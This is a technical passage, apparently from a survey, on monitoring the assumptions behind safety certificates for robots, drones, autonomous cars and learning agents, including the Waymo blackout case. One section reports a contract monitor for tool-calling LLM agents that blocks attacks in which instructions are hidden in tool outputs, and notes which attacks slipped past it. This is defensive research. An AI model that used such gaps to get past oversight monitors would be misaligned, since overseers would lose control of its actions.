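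A second version of the detector uses confidence intervals and guarantees limits on both kinds of error. The user sets one maximum probability for reporting a harmful shift when there is none, and another for reporting no harmful shift when the average cost has risen. The detector may also answer "unknown", which counts as neither error. A detector that always answered "unknown" would satisfy both guarantees, so the detector's usefulness has to be tested in experiments.

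In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs from 500 simulated examples, with a certified failure rate of 10%. When Farid and colleagues gave it bowls, both versions of the detector reported a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. Neither reported a shift for new mugs. In another experiment, a drone used a depth image to avoid obstacles. With a fan at full power, blowing at up to about 5 metres per second, both versions detected the shift after 10 flights. The depth image doesn't show wind, so a detector that uses only the policy's inputs or outputs would probably have missed it. But 10 flights weren't enough to confirm a shift when the gaps between obstacles became smaller.

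The detector ignores changes that don't raise the cost. In simulated environments with four randomly placed obstacles, the drone's average cost was almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors, which look for unusual outputs from the neural network, reported a shift in 100% and 98.6% of the batches, while the detector based on cost did so in 0.1%. For someone relying on the certificate, it is better not to report a shift here, since the drone was performing about as well as before.

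Because the detector measures results, it needs no variables for wind or bowls, which avoids part of the vocabulary problem. It still has to measure those results accurately. If a robot's sensor records failed grasps as successful, the robot will keep failing and the detector won't detect it.

The 5% error rate applies only if the user fixes the batch size beforehand. Checking after every trial and stopping at the first alarm makes a false alarm more likely. Newer sequential tests account for repeated checking. The one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), for example, can compare two policies, or one policy under two sets of conditions, and stops once it has enough evidence. A more basic limitation is that the detector can't react until the robot has failed. That is acceptable for dropped mugs, but a designer can't wait for three crashes to learn that a car has left its distribution.

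### One environment, mostly new tasks and unknown distances

None of these bounds applies to a single environment. Suppose a household robot fails in 5% of homes on average. That figure is useful to a buyer before she tries the robot, but if the robot then fails on her staircase every time, the certificate is still correct and doesn't help her. The certificate of Schnitzer and colleagues is more informative for her because it bounds the share of homes where the robot performs well, but it can't identify those homes. A guarantee for one home would need either data from that home or a proof that covers every home in a set that includes it.

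The bounds are also of little use when most tasks are new. If 90% of tasks are new, the delivery robot's certificate allows a failure rate of up to 90.5%. The robot may handle the new tasks well, but the old sample contains no evidence about them.

Finally, the designer can't know the distance from D to D′ without samples from D′. If new tasks are easy to recognize, a modest number of samples is enough. For example, if none of 300 independent recent tasks is new, the share of new tasks is below 1% with 95% confidence. In general the distance is much harder to estimate. Two samples of cluttered rooms will have no room in common, so the designer can't tell by comparing them directly whether they come from the same distribution or from completely different ones. The designer has to assume something about which differences matter.

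A designer who has samples from D′ and can measure failures on them may not need the distance. In the obstacle experiment, 10,000 environments from the old distribution gave a certified failure rate of 18.5% within the radius, while training directly on 500 environments from the new distribution gave 17.0%. A stated radius is therefore most useful before deployment, when the designer has no new samples and must choose the radius by judgement. In an open-ended environment, the new distribution will also change, so the 500 samples support a certificate only until the next shift.

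## Detecting a violation in time to act

A detector that counts failures, like the one Farid and colleagues built, can't raise an alarm until the robot has failed. A monitor that checks the assumption itself can sometimes raise one earlier. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, express what such a monitor adds to a contract as

(A → G) ∧ (¬A → Alarm)

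A system that satisfies this formula never fails silently, because either its guarantee holds or there is an alarm. But the formula doesn't require the alarm to come early enough to be useful. For that, three conditions have to hold:

- Observability: the violation affects something that the monitor observes.
- Finite time: the monitor can recognize the violation after finitely many steps.
- Time to respond: when the alarm comes, the system can still prevent or limit the harm.

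In the two-client arbiter, a collision appears on the input lines in the step where it happens, so a monitor can detect it at once. But no combination of grants satisfies the guarantee in that step, so detection can only help to limit the damage afterwards.

### What program code can observe

A program usually receives its inputs through library functions, which may discard information before any monitor in the program can check it. Sokolsky and colleagues show this with a small program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings. The program's contract assumes that each line of input contains one point, with a timestamp, latitude and longitude. The latitude must lie between −90 and 90, the longitude between −180 and 180, and the timestamps must never decrease.

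The paper compares two versions of the program. One reads the input number by number and skips any spaces and line breaks. The other reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers from it. Both are correct when the input has the assumed format, and both can use the same monitor, which checks the ranges and the order of the timestamps after the program has read the numbers.

| Change in the input | Version that reads number by number | Version that reads line by line |
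|---|---|---|
| Each point gains an altitude | Wrong result, alarm likely | Correct result, no alarm |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result, no alarm | Wrong result, no alarm |

When the input includes the added altitudes, the first version reads an altitude as the next timestamp. If the last timestamp was 1,000 and the altitude is 16 metres, the timestamps appear to decrease and the monitor raises an alarm. When the input has no line breaks, the second version reads the entire journey as a single line and keeps only the first point. That point is valid, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the program has lost the rest of the journey.

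Sokolsky and colleagues use the term "internal assumption" for the condition the monitor can check, to distinguish it from the assumption in the contract. They verified that every input in the correct format satisfies the internal assumption, which rules out false alarms. But some inputs in the wrong format, such as one without line breaks, also satisfy it, so the monitor misses them. A designer can compare the two assumptions to compute which violations will go undetected. It is harder to work out which of those violations would do harm, because each version of the program tolerates one of the two changes.

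The designer can close this gap by adding the number of points to the end of the input, or by placing the monitor inside the library, where it can check the line breaks. Both remedies require someone to have thought of the missing information. They don't solve the vocabulary problem, in which no variable registers the new situation.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has to evaluate a run before it is over. Researchers in run-time verification, which checks properties of programs as they run, often use four verdicts. A property is permanently true if every continuation of the run satisfies it, and permanently false if every continuation violates it. Otherwise it is currently true if the run would satisfy it by stopping now, and currently false if not.

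For example, an agent that issues refunds may depend on a policy service to authorize them. The table shows the verdicts on two assumptions about that service.

| Event | "No authorization is malformed" | "Every query eventually gets an answer" |
|---|---|---|
| The session begins | Currently true | Currently true |
| The agent sends a query | Currently true | Currently false |
| A valid authorization arrives | Currently true | Currently true |
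| The agent sends another query | Currently true | Currently false |
| A malformed authorization arrives | Permanently false | Currently true |

The assumption about malformed authorizations is a safety property, so one bad message is enough to prove a violation. The assumption about answers is a liveness property, so no finite run can refute it, and its verdict can change back and forth forever. A monitor that waits for a permanent verdict on it will never raise an alarm.

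*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) combines the verdicts on the assumption and the guarantee into one verdict on the contract. The paper applies this method to large language model agents that act by calling tools.

| Contract verdict | During the session | At the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption is permanently false | The assumption is false |
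| FAIL | The guarantee is permanently false and the assumption is not | The assumption is true and the guarantee is false |
| ACTIVE | Anything else | Both are true |

The IDLE verdict prevents silent failure because it signals that the contract has stopped applying, whereas an ordinary check of A → G would just return "true". Under ACTIVE, a required action may still be outstanding. FAIL is not always final. If the agent breaks its guarantee and a malformed authorization arrives later, the verdict changes to IDLE because the run as a whole then satisfies A → G.

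The check at the end of the session catches the liveness violations that no earlier check could. If a query is still waiting then, the assumption is false. An agent's session ends, but a power station's controller may run indefinitely. Its designer can instead set a deadline for each answer, but a short deadline will cause alarms about answers that are merely slow, and a long one may leave too little time to act on a violation.

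Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor on SOPBench, a collection of customer-service tasks with explicit rules, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The rules permit the requested action in some tasks and forbid it in others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
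| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contract monitor | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The monitor did much better than the alternatives here because the rules concern tool calls, which it can observe. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that tools return. The monitor cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only affected the wording of the agent's reply. On a third benchmark, of 571 recorded conversations, 97% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it missed 13% of the unsafe cases. These benchmarks mainly test rules for the agent's own actions, so they give little evidence about how often the monitor would detect a broken assumption about the environment.

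### Combining uncertain monitors

Many assumptions concern quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as road friction or sensor error, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that such an assumption holds. A guarantee usually depends on several assumptions, so the designer also needs a way to combine the estimates.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies how to combine monitors' estimates of the probability that each assumption holds, for systems with neural-network controllers. If two assumptions are independent and both monitors are accurate, the probability that both assumptions hold is the product of the estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Without independence, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, so the product is off by at most 0.08. The error can be larger when the estimates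 are lower. Two estimates of 0.5 give 0.25, but the true probability would be 0 if each assumption held only when the other failed.

The estimates also have to be calibrated, so that an assumption holds in 80% of the cases where its monitor gives a confidence of 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues focus on overestimates, because an overconfident monitor can miss a danger while an underconfident one only causes false alarms. They prove that if the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the combined monitor overestimates the chance of safety by no more than it overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold. This follows because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold and may also be safe when they don't. But their bound for the product is loose, allowing an overestimate of up to 0.25 even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

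They tested the product in two simulations. In the first, which they ran 2,002 times, an underpowered car has to build up speed on the opposite slope to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One assumption covers the starting position and the sensor errors, and the other covers the car's motion, including how steep the hill is. In half the runs, on average, the hill was steeper than the controller's verification had assumed. In the second simulation, which they ran 194 times, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. One assumption covers its position and heading, and the other covers its motion, which a stuck fin could change.

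The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor gives a safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. To find the largest overestimate, the researchers grouped the predictions into ten bands of confidence and took the result from the worst band.

| Monitor | Car: ranking score | Car: largest overestimate | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: largest overestimate |
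|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The product was better than either monitor alone on every measure in the table, though only slightly better than the better monitor at ranking the vehicle's cases. But with an overestimate of 0.18, a predicted 95% chance of safety could correspond to a true chance of 77%, which would be unacceptable for most safety-critical systems.

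Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the individual monitors to penalize overconfidence more heavily. This removed the overestimates for the underwater vehicle, but the largest overestimate for the car hardly changed because the second monitor became less reliable in the cases where its confidence was above 90%. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not as the final judgment on safety.

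A system can still avoid an accident when confidence is low. When an assumption was false, the car still reached the top in 18% of cases, and the vehicle stayed within its limits in 6%. The monitors were useful for predicting safety because these figures were low. If the verification had covered only a small part of the situations where the systems were safe, the monitors would have raised many more unnecessary alarms.

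### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function whose value shows that a system will stay away from unsafe states. A designer who has one doesn't need to calculate every possible future path of the system. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use a version called a control barrier function. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x and has to satisfy three conditions:

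1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. ∇B(x)·ẋ + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, so ∇B(x)·ẋ is the rate at which B changes. α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition limits how fast B can fall, and this limit shrinks to 0 as B approaches 0. A system that starts with B at 0 or above can therefore never reach an unsafe state.

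When chance affects the system, the certificate can only limit the probability of harm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of the certificate B, so that low values are safe. B is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never increases from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start.

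Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with its dock at 0 metres and a staircase at 10 metres. At each step it moves one metre towards either end with equal probability, and it stops when it reaches the dock or the staircase. Let B(x) = x/10. The expected value of B stays the same from step to step, and B is 1 at the staircase, so B is a valid certificate. A robot that starts at 1 metre has at most a 10% chance of falling down the stairs.

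Suppose the floor starts to slope, so that the robot moves towards the staircase 60% of the time. The expected value of B then rises by 0.02 at each step, which violates the last condition. The true chance of a fall is about 34%, but the certificate still gives 10%.

### Re-checking a learned certificate during operation

Designers now often train a neural network to act as the barrier function. Such a certificate may be wrong even if the environment behaves as assumed, and checking it for every state can take too long. Henzinger and colleagues used a standard tool to verify several of these networks for a satellite that must approach another while staying within its line of sight. Verification took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons, but was unfinished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

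The monitor checks only the states the satellite could reach in the near future. At each step, it computes a region certain to contain the satellite's path up to some horizon. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the boundary B(x) = 0 that lies in the region. If any condition fails there, the monitor issues a warning.

The timing of these checks is part of the proof. Let ε be the time between observations and h the time the fallback needs. Each check must look ahead by h + 2ε and finish within ε. The extra 2ε covers the time until the next check has finished. If the satellite's position arrives every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 5 seconds, the monitor must check the next 5.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

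Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on 323 simulated approaches. The largest network had 16 layers and an invalid certificate, and the number of approaches that triggered a warning depended strongly on how far ahead the monitor looked.

| Time checked in advance | Approaches with a warning, out of 323 |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 |
| 8 s | 31 |
| 12 s | 68 |
| 16 s | 124 |
| 20 s | 181 |

There were no warnings for the two networks that had passed full verification. A longer horizon leaves more time to respond, but it also enlarges the region to include more states that the satellite would never visit. Some of the 181 warnings may therefore concern faults in the certificate that would not have mattered on that approach.

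The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 0.1 seconds between control decisions. But the proof requires every check to finish in time, and an average doesn't establish this. The monitor also relies on a model of how the satellite moves and on known limits on its thrust. If a thruster sticks, the satellite may leave the region the monitor has checked.

The monitor of Cao and colleagues doesn't need a model, because it uses only the movements it observes. It tests whether B rises more than chance would explain. It starts with a score M of 1 and after each step multiplies it by

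1 + λδ

where δ is the change in B and λ is a weight of at least 0 that the monitor chooses from earlier steps. The score works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, the bets are not in the gambler's favour, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. Unlike the detector of Farid and colleagues in its simpler form, this monitor can check after every step without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

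In one simulated system with a valid certificate, the monitor raised no alarms in a million runs. Cao and colleagues then added a disturbance from step 100 onwards, which invalidated the certificate, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs. These alarms were correct because the certificate no longer applied, even though none of the disturbed runs reached an unsafe state.

### False alarms and missed violations

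The limit α applies only to false alarms. It does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a violation, let alone in time. A limit on false alarms can even make some misses unavoidable, as the robot in the corridor shows. With a level floor and a valid certificate, 10% of runs end in a fall by chance. A monitor that raised an alarm before every fall would therefore raise false alarms in at least 10% of these runs. If the designer allows only 5%, some sequences of moves must lead to a fall without an alarm. The same sequences can occur when the floor slopes, and the monitor will miss those falls too.

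Cao and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a robot arm performing three tasks under the control of a pre-trained neural network. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180° or pushing its hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. The researchers also varied how strong the evidence had to be to trigger an alarm early in a run.

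| Alarm threshold early in the run | Proved limit on false alarms | Faulty runs in which the arm left its safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none needed | 83 of 180 |
| Higher than usual | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Usual | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Lower than usual | 27% | 19 of 180 |

The settings in the second and third rows have the same limit on false alarms but very different numbers of missed or late detections. The lowest threshold worked best. Its limit on false alarms is weaker, but in practice it caused none in runs without a fault. Still, in some runs the arm left its safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

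The limit also applies to each run separately. At 5% per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent runs could be as high as 64%. A designer can divide a total allowance among the runs, but this raises each threshold and makes the monitor slower to detect real violations. How many violations the monitor will miss depends on how large and sudden they are, so the designer can't calculate it from the false-alarm limit without a further assumption about them.

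### The fallback controller and its assumptions

An alarm is only useful if something can respond to it. In the Simplex architecture, a common design in control engineering, a simple and verified backup controller can override the main one. It seems natural to treat this fallback controller as the part that works when everything else fails, but it has assumptions of its own:

- There is a safe state.
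- The system can reach it in time.
- The state stays safe for as long as the system has to remain there.

The robot arm could reach a safe state almost at once by stopping. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, and a satellite keeps moving after it switches off its thrusters. Their fallbacks have to keep controlling the vehicle, which requires working sensors and motors. If a fault disables these, the fallback fails along with the main controller.

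The time needed to reach a safe state determines how early the alarm must come. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to detect a problem, the car travels another 10 metres, so the fallback can prevent a collision only if the obstacle is more than 35 metres away when the problem arises. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe mechanism may react too late when a system is already near the edge of its certified region. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs in another simulated system from 43% to 23%. In the remaining unsafe runs, no alarm came early enough for stopping to help.

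Whether a state stays safe depends on the environment, which may have just changed unexpectedly. A parked car is usually harmless, but it becomes a hazard if it blocks a fire engine.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. Waymo operates driverless taxis in the city. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

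According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager told city officials the cars had coped well at first. The system became overloaded in the evening, as the cars met more dark junctions.

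The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though one car may account for several of them. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA counts at least three cars that did so. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

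The Waymo case shows how a fallback's assumptions can fail, although Waymo's fallback did not rest on a published formal certificate. The main problem was the response rather than detection. The cars are designed to recognize dark traffic lights and crossed thousands of junctions where the lights were out. But a car that waits for confirmation relies on someone to answer soon, and how soon they can answer depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation.

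With isolated cases, this reliance is reasonable. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time. On average 10 cars need help at once, and if their problems are independent, the chance that more than 25 do is below 1 in 10,000. Twenty operators who each handle two requests a minute could easily keep up with 30 requests a minute. But a power cut affects many cars for the same reason, so their problems are not independent. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes. (These figures are only an illustration, because Waymo's account doesn't include its staffing or the number of requests.)

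So the fallback was not sound when many cars needed an operator at once. Each car could have a correct proof that it remains safe if an operator answers within a minute, but together these proofs would not cover the fleet, because the cars share the operators and each request makes the other cars wait longer. A contract for the fleet would have to limit the number of simultaneous requests or give each car a fallback that doesn't depend on a shared resource.

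Stopping also did not put the cars in a state that stayed safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't complete its journey. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the jams show why the industry's standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A brief stop at a junction may be acceptable, but the risk grows with the length of the stop and the number of cars stopped.

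The next safeguard was overloaded too. Emergency staff could call a special Waymo phone line to get a car moved. They made 31 calls and waited on hold for 53 minutes during at least one of them, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A backup that relies on the same company's staff as the first safeguard can easily fail at the same time.

Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Parking works better for a large number of cars because it doesn't require an operator's answer at every junction, but the cars still have to share the free space at the side of the road. For future power cuts, Waymo is giving its cars information about the outage so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. This should reduce the backlog, but the cars will make more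 of these crossings without a person checking them.

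## Revising the assumption after it has failed

Waymo revised its procedure for dark junctions after the power cut exposed the weakness of the old one. A designer with a formal certificate can respond to a violation similarly, by weakening the assumption until it allows what happened and then looking for a controller that meets the revised contract. If one exists, its certificate covers more environments than the old one.

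### Repairing a specification

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, automate this for GR(1) specifications. Their method starts from a realizable specification with assumptions A and guarantees G, and a finite trace that violates A. A valid repair (A′, G′) has to meet four conditions:

- The observed trace satisfies A′.
- A′ is weaker than A, so it still allows everything that A allowed.
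- G′ is either the same as G or weaker.
- Some controller meets the contract (A′, G′).

Assuming nothing and guaranteeing nothing always meets these conditions, so the method also has to look for repairs that keep as much as possible. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the assumptions that the trace violates and leaves the others alone.
2. It generates weaker versions of each violated assumption that allow the trace. It can add a condition to the left side of an implication, add an alternative to the right side, or replace "now" with "eventually".
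3. It checks whether a controller exists for each version. If any version has one, the guarantees stay as they are.
4. If no version has one, it takes the strongest weakened assumption and asks the synthesis tool for a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to defeat every controller. It extracts finite runs from the counter-strategy, weakens the guarantees that those runs violate, and checks again. It repeats this until a controller exists.
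5. It discards the repairs that are worse than others and tries to combine the rest into one.

The search always ends because a finite set of variables allows only finitely many weakenings, but in the worst case it ends with no guarantees.

### The bus arbiter

Their main example is an arbiter for a bus that connects the parts of a chip. Two devices, called masters, request the bus with r₀ and r₁, and the arbiter answers with g₀ and g₁. Unlike the earlier two-client arbiter, it may take its time. A third party can lock the bus, and the input a is true while the bus is active. The guarantees are

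□(r₀ → ◇g₀) ∧ □(r₁ → ◇g₁) ∧ □(¬a → (¬g₀ ∧ ¬g₁)) ∧ □¬(g₀ ∧ g₁)

Suppose a system controls a bus shared by two masters. It guarantees that every request eventually gets a grant, that no master gets a grant while the bus is locked, and that the two masters never get grants at the same time. These guarantees depend on the assumption □a, "the bus is always active", which fails if the bus is locked at the first step.

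An earlier repair method, by Buckworth and colleagues, dropped the assumption and also the guarantee that nobody gets a grant while the bus is locked. A controller can satisfy the remaining specification while ignoring *a* completely and granting access to a locked bus.

Georgescu and colleagues point out that weakening □a to □◇a, "the bus is active infinitely often", preserves every guarantee. The controller grants nothing while the bus is locked and alternates between the masters whenever it is active. Each master then gets infinitely many grants, so no request waits forever.

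The drawback of the new assumption, □◇a, is that it is a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute. The bus can stay locked for a week while both masters wait, and a monitor that would have reported the first locked step under the old assumption will report nothing. The repair method can't start either, because it needs a finite trace that violates the assumption. If the bus never becomes active again, the failure goes unreported.

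A deadline would make violations detectable again. If the designer assumes that the bus is active at least once in any 100 consecutive steps, the alternating controller answers every request within 200 steps. But one trace with a single locked step gives the designer little basis for choosing the deadline.

Georgescu and colleagues propose a third repair, □((g₀ ∨ g₁) → a), which lets the bus be locked only when neither master has a grant. They say this keeps every guarantee too, but it is hard to see how. Suppose the bus stays locked forever while master 0 keeps requesting. A controller that never grants satisfies the assumption but leaves the request unanswered, while one that grants anyway breaks the rule about locked buses and, by granting, makes the assumption false. So a controller could meet this contract only by falsifying the assumption, which the strict reading of GR(1) is meant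 to prevent.

### Five case studies

Georgescu and colleagues compared their method with a simpler baseline on five small specifications, each with one violating trace. The baseline can only remove formulas. It deletes every violated assumption and then, if no controller exists, deletes as few guarantees as it can.

| Case study | Guarantees lost by removing formulas | Guarantees lost by weakening them | Specifications examined while weakening |
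|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | None | None | 21 |
| Traffic lights, updated version | None | None | 21 |
| Traffic lights, single version | Some | None | 12 |
| Bus arbiter | Some | None | 831 |
| Mine pump | One of two rules for the pump | None | 4,571 |

Weakening also kept stronger assumptions than removal in all five cases, which is good evidence that deleting whole formulas discards more than necessary. The evidence is weaker for larger systems, because no specification had more than seven variables, and the method already had to examine thousands of candidates for the mine pump, which has only three.

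The mine pump example also shows that keeping every guarantee can be less useful than it sounds. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must be off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original assumption is that high water and methane never occur together, but they do in the trace. The baseline offers two repairs, each of which drops one rule. Depending on which repair is chosen, synthesis then returns a pump that always runs or one that never runs.

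A pump cannot be on and off at once, so if the repaired contract still guarantees both rules, its assumption can hold only in runs of the new controller where high water and methane never coincide. The repaired assumption may allow the observed trace, but only because the pump did something in that trace that the new controller avoids. If high water and methane coincide again while the new controller is running, the new certificate will not apply.

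Georgescu and colleagues describe a more useful manual repair, which requires the pump to run when the water is high *and there is no methane*. This weakens one guarantee but lets the contract cover the event that caused the trouble. An automatic method that ranks guarantees by logical strength alone would place this repair below the one that keeps both rules.

### One trace fits many repairs

The arbiter's single locked step led to 308 logically different repairs, and the mine pump's trace led to 1,218. Choosing among them requires guessing what else the environment might do.

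The usual advice is to choose the weakest assumption that still supports the guarantees, since the system then works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues instead recommend the strongest assumption that allows the trace. They argue that weakening the assumption further than the trace requires is a guess that may be wrong, and that correcting it later can mean giving up a guarantee.

An example based on one of theirs shows the problem. An output c must be on exactly when input a is on or input b has been on for two steps in a row, and c must be on infinitely often. The designer assumes that a is always on. Then a goes off at a step where b is on. Two different repairs keep all the guarantees:

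- □(a ∨ b): at every step, at least one of the inputs is on.
- □◇a: a is on again and again.

Suppose the designer chooses the second repair, and a later fails permanently while b stays on. The first repair would have covered this. The designer now needs an assumption that allows both kinds of behaviour, and the strongest one that GR(1) can express is □◇(a ∨ b). This also allows b to come on at every other step while a stays off, in which case c never comes on. No controller can meet all the guarantees under this assumption, so the designer has to drop a guarantee. "Either the first assumption or the second" would have been enough, but GR(1) cannot express it.

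The cautious choice is a stronger assumption, which excludes more behaviour, so the next surprise is more likely to violate it. Each repair is smaller, but the designer will probably have to make more of them. The method's final step makes violations more likely still, because it joins the assumptions of the best repairs with "and", and the result excludes whatever any one of them excluded.

### Shields and learned models

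For a learning agent, the assumption is often a model of how the environment responds to actions. A shield is a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any action it cannot prove safe enough under this model. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state.

When these probabilities are unknown, the shield can estimate them as intervals. Suppose the limit on accidents is 5%. An action leads to an icy patch with a probability between 10% and 30%, and 20% of visits to the patch end in an accident. At worst the risk is 0.3 × 20% = 6%, so a cautious shield blocks the action. If more data narrows the interval to between 12% and 20%, the worst case falls to 4% and the shield allows the action.

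In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build such a shield from transitions sampled beforehand. The shield tracks how much probability of a violation is still allowed, and reduces that amount whenever the agent takes a risk. They prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities within the intervals. In their experiments, agents collected more reward as the number of samples grew, while shields based on single estimates instead of intervals could let agents violate the safety limit.

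The proof allows the probabilities to change during a run, as long as they stay inside the intervals. Wide intervals therefore protect against some drift in the environment. Collecting more data narrows the intervals, which makes the shield less restrictive but removes that protection. The shield also needs a finite description of the states that matter for safety.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield while the agent is learning. The agent counts the transitions it sees, and every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the model and computes a new shield. The default shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those nearly as safe as the safest.

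The experiments ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping at each step. The adaptive shield reduced the final policy's unsafe episodes from 40.1% to none. In another, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. There the shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9%, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield computed from the true probabilities was about as safe, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, and allowed a reward of 19.86. Much of the lost reward was therefore due to not knowing the model.

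A cautious shield can also prevent its own improvement. It can't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from untried ones, so it blocks both, and the agent never collects the data that would show an untried action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. The agent missed better routes in two of the environments without these exceptions. The exceptions also mean the agent sometimes learns that an action is unsafe by taking it, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

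Building the shield requires knowing every state and every possible transition in advance, and assuming that the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the old data skews the estimates. Suppose a robot has slipped on 100 of 10,000 floor crossings, and a new polish then raises the chance of slipping from 1% to 10%. After 1,000 more crossings, the robot has slipped about 200 times in 11,000, so the estimate is 1.8%. A 99% confidence interval calculated as if nothing had changed would end below 4%. The designer could discard old data, but would then have wider intervals and a more restrictive shield.

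*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with changes in physical quantities that the agent can't observe, such as friction or mass. The program learns a set of basic motion patterns in advance and predicts each next state as a weighted sum of them. During operation, it recalculates the weights from recent transitions, so the predictions adapt without retraining. The shield then adds a safety margin based on recent prediction errors.

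They trained simulated robots with physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with extra obstacles and with parameters from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true parameters as input. Each result comes from only three training runs. The shield ran full safety checks in 7% to 29% of cases, depending on the task, and made episodes up to about 45% slower.

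The proved bound on the average rate of violations is

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε accounts for steps where the shield can't find a safe action. With δ = 2% and safe actions always available, the bound is 2%. If ε is one half, it is 51%. The theorem also takes for granted that the margin remains accurate as conditions change, which is the very thing an unfamiliar environment puts in doubt. Kwon and colleagues themselves warn of "false confidence" when users trust the guarantee outside its assumptions, or when the training data covers extreme conditions poorly.

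### Tracing a discrepancy to one premise

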